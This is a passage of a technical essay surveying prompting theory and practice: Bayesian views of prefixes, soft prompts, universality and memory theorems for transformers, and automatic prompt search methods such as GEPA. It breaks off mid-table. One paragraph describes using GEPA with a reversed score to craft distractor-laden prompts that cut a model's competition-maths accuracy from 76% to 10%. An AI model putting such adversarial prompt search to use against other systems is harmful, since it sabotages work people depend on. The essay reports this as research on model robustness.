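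Ten heads in a row raise the ratio to about 276,000, although a real 0.7 coin produces such a run less than 3% of the time. A prompt of all heads is therefore the best one for this predictor, but someone who didn't know about the 0.2 coin would have trouble explaining why.

The same thing can happen with demonstrations by experts, a common kind of prompt. Wenliang and colleagues trained predictors on records of players choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The players' skill ranged from random choice to a near-optimal strategy. They looked for a prompt of eight plays that would make the predictor play 300 rounds on new machines as well as possible. The predictor earned less with prompts taken from the expert player than with the best prompt from an exhaustive search, and even less than with a handwritten prompt that stuck with the rewarding machine. One likely reason is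 that an expert tries both machines at first, which is hard to tell apart from random choice over only eight plays.

### Two coins at once

Now suppose each new sequence comes from either a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin, with equal probability. The ideal predictor starts at 0.5 and moves quickly towards 0.2 or 0.8. A single head makes the 0.8 coin four times as likely as the 0.2 coin, so the prediction becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

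A predictor trained on coins of every bias would need a posterior with two peaks to behave like this. After a prefix of h heads and t tails, its posterior is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ, which has only one peak, at h/(h + t), regardless of the number or order of the flips. A prefix with equal numbers of heads and tails puts that peak at 0.5, a bias that neither of the two target coins has.

The table compares the ideal predictor for this target with the Laplace rule, first without a prefix and then after a prefix of three heads and three tails.

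| Real flips so far | Ideal for two coins | Laplace rule, no prefix | Laplace rule, balanced prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3 heads | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The balanced prefix does worse than no prefix because it is evidence for a fair coin. Without a prefix, the Laplace rule does well at first but then does worse than the ideal predictor, which uses the fact that only two coins are possible. After six heads and four tails, the ideal predictor assigns the 0.8 coin sixteen times the probability of the other, while the Laplace rule estimates that the coin is nearly fair.

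Genewein and colleagues measure such differences by cumulative regret, which is a predictor's total loss on a sequence minus the total loss of a predictor that knows the coin's bias. The ideal two-coin predictor starts with half its weight on the right coin, so its regret never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Without a prefix, the Laplace rule's expected regret on a 0.2 or 0.8 coin is about 1.5 after 50 flips and 2.2 after 200, and it keeps growing.

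This limit applies to a single prompt. Wenliang and colleagues suggest combining several prompted copies of the predictor, each focused on one coin. Someone who only wants to generate sequences from the mixture could prepare one long prompt per coin and pick one at random for each sequence.

### The experiments with real networks

Genewein and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer, the attention-based design behind current language models, on the random coins. The LSTM had a single layer of 128 units, and the transformer had a single attention layer and vectors of 128 entries. The researchers then adapted both networks to each target with 1,000 training steps on sequences of 50 flips, and tested the adapted networks on 2,048 new sequences of 200 flips. They repeated every adaptation ten times.

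The main experiments used prefixes of length six. There are only 64 hard prefixes of that length, so the researchers could try them all. Under the Laplace rule, the prediction after six flips is always a multiple of one eighth, so no hard prefix can produce exactly 0.2. A soft prompt of the same length has 6 × 128 = 768 adjustable numbers. Two intermediate methods used vectors with two entries, one for heads and one for tails. The entries had to be probabilities in one method and could be any numbers in the other.

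The weight-tuning methods trained all the weights, only the first layer, only the last layer, or both of those layers. For the transformer, another method trained a rank-4 LoRA update.

| Starting network and target | Hard prefix | Soft prompt | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, one 0.2 coin | Not optimal | Optimal for both networks | Very good with most methods |
| Trained, two-coin mixture | Not optimal | Better than no prompt, but not optimal | Optimal with several methods, including full tuning and LoRA |
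| Untrained transformer, two-coin mixture or random coins | Ineffective | Nearly optimal for 50 flips, then much worse | Very good with LoRA |
| Untrained LSTM, same targets | Ineffective | Very little effect | Better than soft prompts |

For the single coin, the soft prompt brought the prediction to 0.2 and largely kept it there for 200 flips, four times the length used in tuning. No six real flips could do this. A soft prompt could do it in a transformer by receiving such high attention scores that later flips hardly count. Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts pushed the transformer's activations well outside their usual range without making its later behaviour unstable.

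The two intermediate methods didn't reach the optimum, even though their vectors also lay outside the set of real tokens. The networks use a linear map to turn each two-entry input into a 128-entry vector, so these prefixes could reach only a small part of the space available to a soft prompt. Genewein and colleagues point out that large language models, unlike these networks, usually have far more tokens in the vocabulary than entries in an embedding. The advantage of soft prompts over other learned inputs may therefore be smaller in those models.

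On the two-coin mixture, lengthening the soft prompt to 25 vectors helped only marginally. The Bayesian argument strictly applies only to hard prefixes, because a soft vector is not a coin flip and has no probability under any coin. Soft prompts failed on the same target, which suggests that the way the trained network updates constrains them too, although gradient descent could have missed a better prompt.

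The results for untrained transformers need a different explanation, because a network with random weights has learned nothing about coins and a prompt can't act as evidence for it. Six learned vectors still made it predict nearly as well as the ideal rule for random coins, which involves dividing the number of heads by the number of flips. This resembles the image experiments in which a learned frame made random networks classify digits. But the prompted behaviour broke down soon after the 50th flip, whereas a soft prompt on the trained network kept working. The untrained LSTM could hardly be prompted, although its tuning was very slow and may not have finished.

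### Where the limits apply

Genewein and colleagues derive two limits from the Bayesian account. The first is that a prompt may be unable to produce a mixed target, such as the pair of coins, even if the training data included every task in the mixture. A mixed target requires several tasks to remain possible, but a prompt tends to narrow the posterior to one.

The second limit concerns tasks that are new in substance. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial probability of each task by how well the task explains the evidence, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero. For a predictor trained on coins of every bias, a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails is new in this sense, but a coin with a bias of exactly 0.2371 isn't, even if that number never came up in training. After a thousand alternating flips, the Laplace rule still gives heads a probability of 0.5 because it ignores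 the order of the flips. The experiments didn't include such a target. To support this limit, Genewein and colleagues cite work by Petrov, Torr and Bibi on what prefixes can't teach a model.

Both limits depend on the training data. If the training coins all have a bias of either 1/3 or 2/3, a prefix of any length with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves both coins equally likely. A prompt can also select a mixture if the training sequences consist of longer and longer segments, each from a newly drawn coin, and different sequences draw from different collections of coins. A prompt with enough segments from a 0.2 coin and a 0.8 coin then shows that the next segment will come from one of these two. Genewein and colleagues call their constructions of this kind somewhat artificial and say they don't reflect how developers currently train large models.

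The most general case is the Solomonoff mixture, a theoretical predictor that gives some initial probability to every sequence a computer program could generate. A prompt can bring it arbitrarily close to any computable target, including the two-coin mixture. The prompt may have to be extremely long, and Genewein and colleagues don't settle whether a short one would be enough.

A large language model falls between the coin predictor and this ideal, but nobody knows exactly where. Its developers never write down a distribution of tasks, so it is hard to say which tasks are new to it. It may also fall short of Bayesian prediction because its training data, size or optimisation were inadequate, or because a prompt is unlike anything in training. Genewein and colleagues list all of these as reasons for caution. They argue that better training should bring models closer to the Bayesian ideal.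 If so, limits that hold for the ideal predictor will not disappear with scale. But larger models also learn from more varied data, which changes what the ideal predictor can do.

Wenliang and colleagues looked for similar patterns in real language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-3 on film reviews and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write many prompts meant to lead to positive or negative reviews. They then measured how well each prompt helped the fine-tuned models predict real reviews. The best prompt for a positive or negative review didn't always express that sentiment. With a sample of 250 reviews, the top-scoring prompt was rarely the best on the full data, and a sample had to include about 1,700 reviews to identify the best prompt half the time. The results resemble those with coins, but they test the Bayesian explanation only loosely, because no one can calculate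 the ideal predictor for film reviews.

### Transformers built for their prompts

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits. They prove that a single frozen transformer can compute almost anything if it gets the right prompt.

In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) consider functions that map one sequence of vectors to another of the same size, with all entries between 0 and 1. The functions must also be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. For any such multiple and any permitted error, they construct one transformer that can approximate all of these functions, each with its own soft prompt.

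The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid. If the input and output are single numbers and the grid has steps of 0.1, there are ten possible inputs with ten possible outputs each, which gives 10¹⁰ different functions. Each function gets a number, the prompt encodes that number, and the transformer's weights contain the instructions for looking up the function's output. Ten prompt entries with ten possible values each are enough to number all the functions. If the input and output are two numbers each, there are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ functions, and the prompt needs 200 entries. The weights must already be able to compute all of these functions, because the prompt only selects one.

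Petrov, Torr and Bibi found a smaller construction in their 2024 paper, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*. According to a survey by Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, it needs only one attention head, and the number of layers only has to grow in proportion to sequence length. Abbasi and Hooshmand also note that the 2024 paper includes no experiments and doesn't show that training could find the necessary prefixes.

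Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, prove a result about hard prompts. They construct a transformer of fixed size that can compute every function a computer can compute, given a suitable prompt made of tokens from a fixed, finite vocabulary. The prompt is literally a computer program. It consists of instructions for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones, which can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit it reads, or halt. Leaving aside how the proof encodes the input, five instructions are enough to reverse one digit:

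| Number | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | If the current digit on tape A is 1, go to instruction 3 |
| 1 | Write 1 on tape A |
| 2 | Halt |
| 3 | Write 0 on tape A |
| 4 | Halt |

The transformer runs the program by writing intermediate steps as tokens, from which it can work out the state of both tapes at any point. Without these steps, a transformer of this kind can't even tell whether a long string has an odd or even number of ones. A calculation that takes an ordinary multi-tape machine t steps takes the transformer at most on the order of t log t steps. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions instead of being spread by softmax.

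All three results show that some transformer, with weights chosen for the purpose, has a prompt for every function in a class. Someone prompting an existing model needs to know which functions have a prompt for that model's weights. The limits for the coin predictor concern existing weights, so they don't contradict the three results. The same authors could therefore prove in 2023 that prefixes have narrow limits in an attention layer with given weights, and in 2024 that prefixes can do almost anything with weights chosen to suit them. "Pretrained" in the later title means only that the weights stay fixed, since no training produced them.

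### Random weights and a prompt that stores examples

The weights don't always have to be designed. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can, given the right soft prompt, approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions that map one vector to one number.

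Their prompt works as a table of examples. For each example input xᵢ with the output yᵢ, they calculate a prompt vector whose value is yᵢ and whose attention score depends on how close the new input x is to xᵢ. The layer's output is then very nearly

Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2b²) · yᵢ / Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2b²)

which is a weighted average of the stored outputs, with the most weight on the nearest examples. The number b sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the prompt stores two examples, 0 → 1 and 1 → 3, and b is 0.5. A new input of 0.25 gives the first example a weight of 0.88 and the second 0.32, so the output is about 1.54.

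Hsu and Lai find each prompt vector by solving a small system of linear equations. An input with p entries gives p + 2 equations, which have a solution for practically every random choice of weights as long as the layer's vectors have at least p + 2 entries. The new input also attends to itself, which would disturb the average, so Hsu and Lai prevent this by adding the same large constant to all the prompt's scores.

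The earlier results for random image networks didn't go this far. But the number of prompt vectors needed can be very large. For Lipschitz functions of one variable, halving the average squared error takes about 2.8 times as many vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the inputs vary in ten independent directions, it takes 64 times as many. The vectors must also get larger as their number grows, whereas real tokens have embeddings of fixed size.

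The theorem makes the success with untrained transformers less surprising, though it doesn't explain it directly, because coin flips come as a sequence rather than a single vector. It also shows that a prompt can make a network compute a function without earlier training on related tasks. In that case, the prompt supplies all the information about the task, and the network provides only a way of comparing inputs.

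### How much a given model can take from a prompt

Wang and colleagues also looked at transformers whose weights someone else has chosen. For a single layer that meets certain conditions, they found two inputs with assigned outputs such that no soft prompt, however long, produces both outputs. Both inputs end with the same token, and the layer's answer appears at that token's position, so both answers draw on the prompt in the same proportions. The prompt therefore pushes both answers in the same direction and can't separate them as required. Hsu and Lai avoid this obstacle because their inputs are single vectors, so two different inputs give the prompt vectors different weights.

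For deeper transformers, Wang and colleagues give conditions under which prompts can't make two different inputs produce exactly the same output. This doesn't rule out the successes of soft prompts on classification, which gives the same label to many inputs, because the right label only has to score highest and the output vectors can differ.

In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on how many arbitrary input-output pairs a prompt can make any given transformer reproduce. The number grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, whatever the transformer's depth.

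The proof is a counting argument. Prompts that differ only slightly lead to almost the same outputs, so there is a limited number of prompts with noticeably different effects. Each additional pair, on the other hand, multiplies the number of output lists that someone might want. Let the prompt have q vectors, and let each input and output have m vectors. No vector is longer than r, and the permitted error is ε. The number L is the largest factor by which the transformer can magnify a difference in its input. Prompts can produce only a small share of all possible output lists once the number of pairs k is well above

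(q / m) · log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

With r = 30, ε = 1, L = 10 and inputs and outputs of one vector each, the formula allows about three pairs per prompt vector, or roughly 300 for a soft prompt of 100 vectors. A deep transformer can have a much larger L. If each of 12 layers could magnify differences 30,000 times, the formula would allow about 56 pairs per vector. The bound is therefore more useful for describing how memory grows with prompt length than for estimating how many facts fit into a particular prompt.

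It also concerns arbitrary pairs, with no rule connecting the inputs to the outputs. "Translate into Hindi" is a short prompt that works for any number of sentences because the model already contains the rule. A prompt that assigns random telephone numbers to names has to supply each number separately. A plain list of examples already stores a number of pairs proportional to its length, so Meyer and colleagues conclude that an optimised soft prompt can improve on it by at most a constant factor.

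They also prove that each transformer has a ceiling on what it can memorise from prompts of any length, and present this as the first formal proof of why language models get worse with long inputs. But their formula puts the ceiling far too high to explain what users observe. Apart from smaller terms, it grows as (2Lr)ᵈ, where d is the number of entries in each vector. With the modest values of L and r above and 768 entries, as in the language model BERT-base, the result has more than 2,000 digits. Real models lose track of long documents well before reaching that ceiling, so something else must cause the decline, perhaps how they learned to distribute their attention.

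The universality constructions can be just as impractical. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one of them would need a prompt with more than 10^(10⁶⁴⁰) numbers to memorise two pairs of short sequences, while the universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The limits on soft prompts also apply to hard prompts. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that hard prompts of polynomial length can't make a fixed transformer solve every task.

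## Written instructions, by hand and by automatic search

Most people redirect a language model by writing an instruction, looking at the answers and revising the instruction, without learning vectors or seeing the weights. This became a serious method in 2020 with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Tom Brown and colleagues tested how much the model could learn from worked examples in its input. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right without examples and 71.2% with them.

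### What the words of a prompt contribute

It was unclear how the examples in a prompt helped the model. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the labels in such examples with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy usually fell by no more than about five percentage points. The examples still showed the possible labels, the kind of input text and the format of an answer. The small drop would make sense if examples mainly select a task the model can already do, as in the Bayesian account of prompting.

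Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick found something similar for instructions in the same year. They trained models on a few examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and put each example into a written template. Many models learned just as fast from templates with an irrelevant or misleading question as from templates that described the task.

Later, in 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the examples instead of randomising them. Small models kept giving the usual labels, while the largest ones often followed the reversed labels. Training on instructions made models better at learning arbitrary labels, but it also made them rely more on what the label words normally mean, so they followed reversed labels less readily.

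Instruction training matters a great deal for written directions. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a request by writing more requests, because lists of requests are common on the web. Instruction training teaches it to carry out the request. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, human evaluators preferred the answers of an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

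This also changed what an automatic search for prompts can achieve. According to *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026), early methods mostly looked for wording that would bring out what the model already knew. A model that follows instructions reliably can also use a strategy that someone else worked out and wrote down. The paper adds that this makes old and new search methods hard to compare, since a good method may have failed only because the models of its time couldn't carry out the instructions it found.

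### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built a search method around this ability. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) improves the prompts of a system that may call a language model several times. One of their test systems answered questions that required information from several Wikipedia articles. It searched with the original question, had the model summarise the results, and then had it write a second search query. The starting prompt for that second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

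GEPA needs training examples, a separate validation set, and code that scores the system's output. One run of the system together with its scoring is a rollout, and the user sets a limit on the number of rollouts. The search then goes as follows:

1. Score the starting prompts on every validation example. They are the first candidate in the pool.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool and one of its prompts to revise, taking the prompts in turn.
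3. Run the candidate on three training examples. Record what the model received and wrote at each step, along with the score and any written feedback, such as a list of the articles the search missed.
4. Give these records and the current prompt to a language model, which writes a new prompt.
5. Run the revised system on the same three examples, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
6. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

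Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the rollouts run out, and GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score. In step 4, the model follows a short fixed instruction, part of which is to "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt.

Always revising the best candidate in step 2 would be the obvious choice, but it can waste the whole budget on a prompt that has nothing left to gain. GEPA instead looks at which candidates do best on each validation example. Suppose there are three candidates and four examples:

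| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

A does at least as well as C on every example and better on one, so GEPA drops C. A and B form the Pareto set because each does better than the other on at least one example. A is best or tied for best on three examples and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. GEPA still picks B some of the time, despite its lower average, because B solves an example that A fails.

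Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. The starting prompts scored 48.8 on average. Always revising the best candidate raised the average to 54.9, while choosing from the Pareto set instead raised it from 48.8 to 61.3.

The prompt for the second search query grew from one sentence to more than a page. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, explains that the first search often finds an article about only part of the question. It then gives advice such as "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1." In one example, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, so the prompt suggests searching for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". GEPA put these instructions together from failed searches,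 though someone who knew the system well could have written them.

The evolved prompts can also contain details from the training data. One task was to rewrite a user's private request so that an outside model could help without learning who the user was. The first three revisions on the path to GEPA's final prompt raised the validation score from 82.3 to 91.0, then 94.4, then 94.7. The final prompt has an instruction to remove all personal names, but it also includes a full name, apparently from a training request, as an example of what to remove. In this system the prompt goes only to the trusted model, so the name doesn't reach the outside one. Anyone who publishes an evolved prompt would still have to check it for such details.

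### The comparison with reinforcement learning

The paper's best-known claim is that GEPA beats reinforcement learning by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The reinforcement learning method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which changes the model's weights. The model answers each question several times, software scores each answer, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Agrawal and colleagues trained a rank-16 LoRA update for 500 steps, with four questions per step and twelve answers per question, for a total of 24,000 rollouts.

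GRPO learns from scores, while GEPA also uses written feedback. If all twelve answers to a question score zero, none beats the average, so the scores give GRPO no indication of what to change. GEPA's feedback on the same failure can still name the missing article.

The other competing method, MIPROv2, also searches for prompts. It has a model propose 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples for each prompt, then uses a statistical model of earlier scores to choose which combinations to try. The table shows test scores for Qwen3 8B, which also wrote its own revised prompts.

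| Task | Starting prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer: finding articles to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: rewriting private requests | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench: obeying exact output rules | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
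| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

More than 90% of GEPA's average lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks in which the model writes search queries. On the other four tasks, the lead averages about 0.7 points. On LiveBench-Math, the lead is less than one question out of about 123. On AIME-2025, GRPO won by six points, or nine of the 150 answers.

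GRPO may also have performed far below its best. On HotpotQA, 24,000 rollouts improved the score by only one point, and on IFBench the trained model did slightly worse than the original. Agrawal and colleagues tried several training settings by hand. They also trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer and found a similar gap, so LoRA probably doesn't explain it. But they note that recent projects with GRPO use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Their experiment is good evidence that a prompt search learns faster, but weaker evidence about how well each method eventually performs.

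The "35 times fewer" figure refers to IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Most of GEPA's rollouts only score candidate prompts on the validation set. It needed between 79 and 737 rollouts on training examples. Rollout counts exclude the calls in which the model writes new prompts, which also cost money. GEPA's runs with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total.

GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 is more consistent. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the starting prompts averaged 53.0, MIPROv2 58.7 and GEPA 65.2, and GEPA was ahead on all six tasks. However, the 12-point lead on AIME-2025 cited in the paper's summary makes GEPA's improvement look larger than it was. That lead comes from Qwen3 8B, where GEPA's prompts raised the score by only five points and MIPROv2's lowered it by seven.

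GEPA's prompts can also help models other than the one that produced them. Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that Qwen3 8B had written for itself, and that model's average score rose by 9.0 points, more than it did when MIPROv2 optimized prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. A soft prompt or a LoRA update can't be transferred to another model family in this way, because its values only work with one set of weights.

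The same search can also look for prompts that make a model perform worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and let GEPA insert irrelevant facts into a plain instruction for competition problems. The resulting prompt included the facts that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open, but it still described the task and the answer format correctly. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, and most of its answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of the number. In 2022, misleading text had surprisingly little effect, even though the models were much less capable than GPT-5 Mini.

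### What the rewriting model needs to read

Agrawal and colleagues call step 4 "reflection" and credit it with much of GEPA's speed. A simpler explanation would be that a language model can write plausible prompts without studying any failures, and that most of the speed comes from picking the prompts that score best.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, used a search inspired by GEPA and varied what the rewriting model could read. Qwen3.5-9B both solved the tasks and rewrote the prompts. It wrote five new prompts in each of 20 rounds, and in most versions of the search, the software first tested each prompt on three examples. The table shows test accuracy for six of the nine versions. LiveBench-Math has its own column because it dominates the averages. The other four datasets are an olympiad mathematics set, a graduate-level science set, HotpotQA and IFBench.

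| What the rewriting model read | LiveBench-Math | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| No search, starting prompt | 34.0 | 48.9 |
| Failures only | 67.7 | 50.4 |
| Failures and successes, in balanced numbers | 62.2 | 51.2 |
| A random mix of results | 47.3 | 50.1 |
| Random results in every other round, nothing in between | 46.6 | 52.2 |
| Nothing, but each new prompt tested on three examples | 46.3 | 51.4 |
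| Nothing, and no such test | 40.8 | 49.0 |

The random mix is closest to what GEPA does, and it did no better overall than a search where the rewriting model saw no examples. So in this set-up, testing the new prompts mattered at least as much as reading the results. Reading failures made a large difference on only one dataset. Zhou and Cheng counted an answer as wrong if it reached the length limit, so part of that gain may come from prompts that got the model to finish within the limit. They warn against interpreting the gain as an improvement in reasoning ability.

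Each result comes from a single search, and differences of a point or two mean little. On HotpotQA, six of the nine versions returned the starting prompt unchanged, yet their scores ranged from 36.2 to 37.6. The model was also small and ran with extended reasoning off, which may have limited how much it could learn from a failure.

The best version on HotpotQA gained 7.7 points, compared with 20 for GEPA. One likely reason is that Zhou and Cheng fixed the search results in advance, so the prompt could only affect how the model read them. GEPA could change the search queries, and the useful advice in its prompt described how the search system behaves, information the model couldn't have had beforehand.

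Vassilyev and colleagues compare reflection to a gradient, since both turn the outcome of a run into a direction for change. They call the likeness functional, because written advice can be wrong, vague or contradictory in ways a gradient can't. The comparison is useful because rewriting prompts causes some of the same problems as training weights. A rule based on one odd failure can make the prompt swing back and forth, and a fix for a new case can overwrite a strategy that worked. They borrowed remedies from training weights, such as learning from several tasks at once and returning to old failures. With these remedies, they improved on strong earlier methods on three benchmarks, but the most helpful remedy varied by task.

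### Training prompts and weights together

A prompt search and reinforcement learning both need a supply of scored answers, so one supply can serve both. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, had a model answer each problem several times under several different system prompts. For the weights, they compared each answer only with others written under the same prompt:

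credit for an answer = its score − average score under that prompt

Suppose prompt A leads to three correct answers out of four and prompt B to one out of four. Their average scores are 0.75 and 0.25. B's single correct answer gets 0.75 credit and each of A's correct answers gets 0.25, so training strengthens B's answer more because it succeeded with less help from the prompt. The prompts themselves are ranked only by average score, so A ranks above B. A language model then reads the answers written under the best prompt and revises that prompt.

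The weights change in every round, so scores from different rounds can't be compared directly. Zhang and colleagues instead treat each round as a tournament and update each prompt's rating based on its rank, much as chess players gain and lose rating points. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after reinforcement learning with a fixed prompt and with evolving prompts. Both versions used LoRA to train the weights.

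| Model and test | Fixed prompt | Evolving prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1, AIME 2025 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1, HMMT November 2025 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1, BeyondAIME after training on the easier AIME | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, questions that need a search engine | 44.2 | 48.6 |

The first three tests are sets of competition mathematics problems. The combination also beat evolving the prompts with frozen weights in every setting. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms, such as a little over one problem out of 30 on AIME 2025 and about three out of 64 on the search questions.

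Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to a split in which the prompt holds facts and rules that can be stated, and the weights hold skills that need practice. The prompts they found for mathematics include tips such as using Möbius inversion, a technique from number theory, for certain sums over pairs of integers with no common factor. A model given this tip can still make mistakes in the calculation, and repeated training on scored answers can reduce them.

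GEPA's results mostly fit this division. Prompts beat reinforcement learning by the most where the model lacked information that fits into a few sentences, such as how a search system behaves. Reinforcement learning won on AIME, where the task is already clear but hard to carry out. Writing code for an unfamiliar chip is another case of missing information. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a recent AMD processor and measured how much of the chip's vector hardware the programs used. With repeated attempts and error messages alone, the average was 4.3%. A single prompt that GEPA produced using the error messages and matching passages from technical manuals raised the average to 26.9%. They didn't try reinforcement learning on this task, but with such a low starting score it would have had few good programs to reinforce.

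### Why the best prompt is hard to find

GEPA returns the best prompt it finds, which may not be the best possible one. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves that finding the best possible prompt is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. Such a method would also provide fast solutions to a large class of other problems for which none are known.

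The proof starts from one of those problems. A logical formula consists of many clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. For each formula, the proof constructs a transformer whose vocabulary has one token for each variable. Repeating the token for a often enough in the prompt sets a to true, and leaving it out sets a to false. The transformer gives each token of the required answer a high probability only if the corresponding clause is true. Apart from two trivial cases, a prompt that produces the whole answer exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The construction needs only one question and one answer.

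The result concerns the worst case, using a small transformer built to be difficult, and applies only to finding the exact optimum. According to the paper, it doesn't extend to methods that accept a local optimum. A good prompt for an ordinary model may be easy to find, as GEPA's use of a few hundred training rollouts suggests.

### Prompts that are too short or too long

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* also proves that, for a given transformer, the prompt's effect on the average loss per answer token shrinks towards zero as answers get longer, if the prompt grows more slowly than the answer. This happens because the prompt competes for attention with the model's own growing answer. Competition for attention also weakens a prefix.

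A small change in the average loss can make a long text much more likely. Suppose a proof has 2,000 tokens, and a short prompt raises the probability of starting with the right method from 0.1 to 0.9 without affecting anything else. The total loss falls by log 9, or about 2.2, which is only about 0.001 per token, but the model is nine times as likely to write the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a short instruction greatly improves results on long tasks. The theorem also treats one particular text as the answer, whereas a user would accept any correct proof.

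At the other extreme, when the prompt is long enough, the question has almost no effect on the answer. If two questions have the same length and end in the same token, the model gives an answer longer than either question nearly the same probability for both, once the prompt is long enough compared with the answer. With four such questions and four different answers, the average loss can't fall much below log 4, about 1.39, which is the loss of a model that gives every right answer a probability of one in four.

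The prompt length at which the theorem applies depends on the transformer, and the theorem doesn't specify it for any real model. If one token of the question has an attention score higher by 10, it gets as much weight as 22,000 tokens of the prompt, so the threshold may be far longer than the prompts people use. GEPA's page of advice for writing a one-line search query produced the largest gains, even though it is many times longer than the query. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because the query is shorter than the text the model receives.

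Prompts proportional in length to the answer can avoid both problems, but the paper proves this only for transformers built for the purpose.

### How many examples a prompt needs

A prompt that works on the examples used to choose it may fail on new ones. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* gives a number of examples N that is always enough:

N ≥ (√(8L·ln(T + 1)) + √(½·ln(1/δ)))² / ε²

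L is the length of the prompt and T is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With probability at least 1 − δ, the success rate on the examples is then within ε of the true rate for every prompt of that length. Longer prompts need more examples for the same reason that larger image programs do. The paper also constructs a transformer and a task for which a prompt somewhat longer than N tokens can work perfectly on N examples and fail on almost everything else. So in the worst case, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length.

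The formula requires far more examples than a real search needs. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens, 95% confidence and an error of at most five percentage points, it requires about 3.6 million examples. GEPA selected much longer prompts using at most 300 validation examples, and those prompts improved results on new questions.

The formula allows for every possible prompt, while a search tries only a small number. For 100 prompts written in advance, a standard inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that all their scores on 300 examples are within 12 points of the true rates. GEPA's candidates aren't quite written in advance, because it uses earlier validation scores to choose which prompts to revise. Zhou and Cheng found that overfitting does occur in practice, with gains on the examples used for selection overstating the gains on new ones, especially for IFBench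 and the science questions.

### A small test of the theorems

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* is mainly theoretical, and its experiments use only 90 AIME problems and four models. The short prompt was a request for a strict, step-by-step proof. The medium prompt was a condensed version of the problem's own solution, about a tenth as long. The long prompt contained all 90 condensed solutions. The table shows how many problems each model solved on the first attempt.

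| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Short | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
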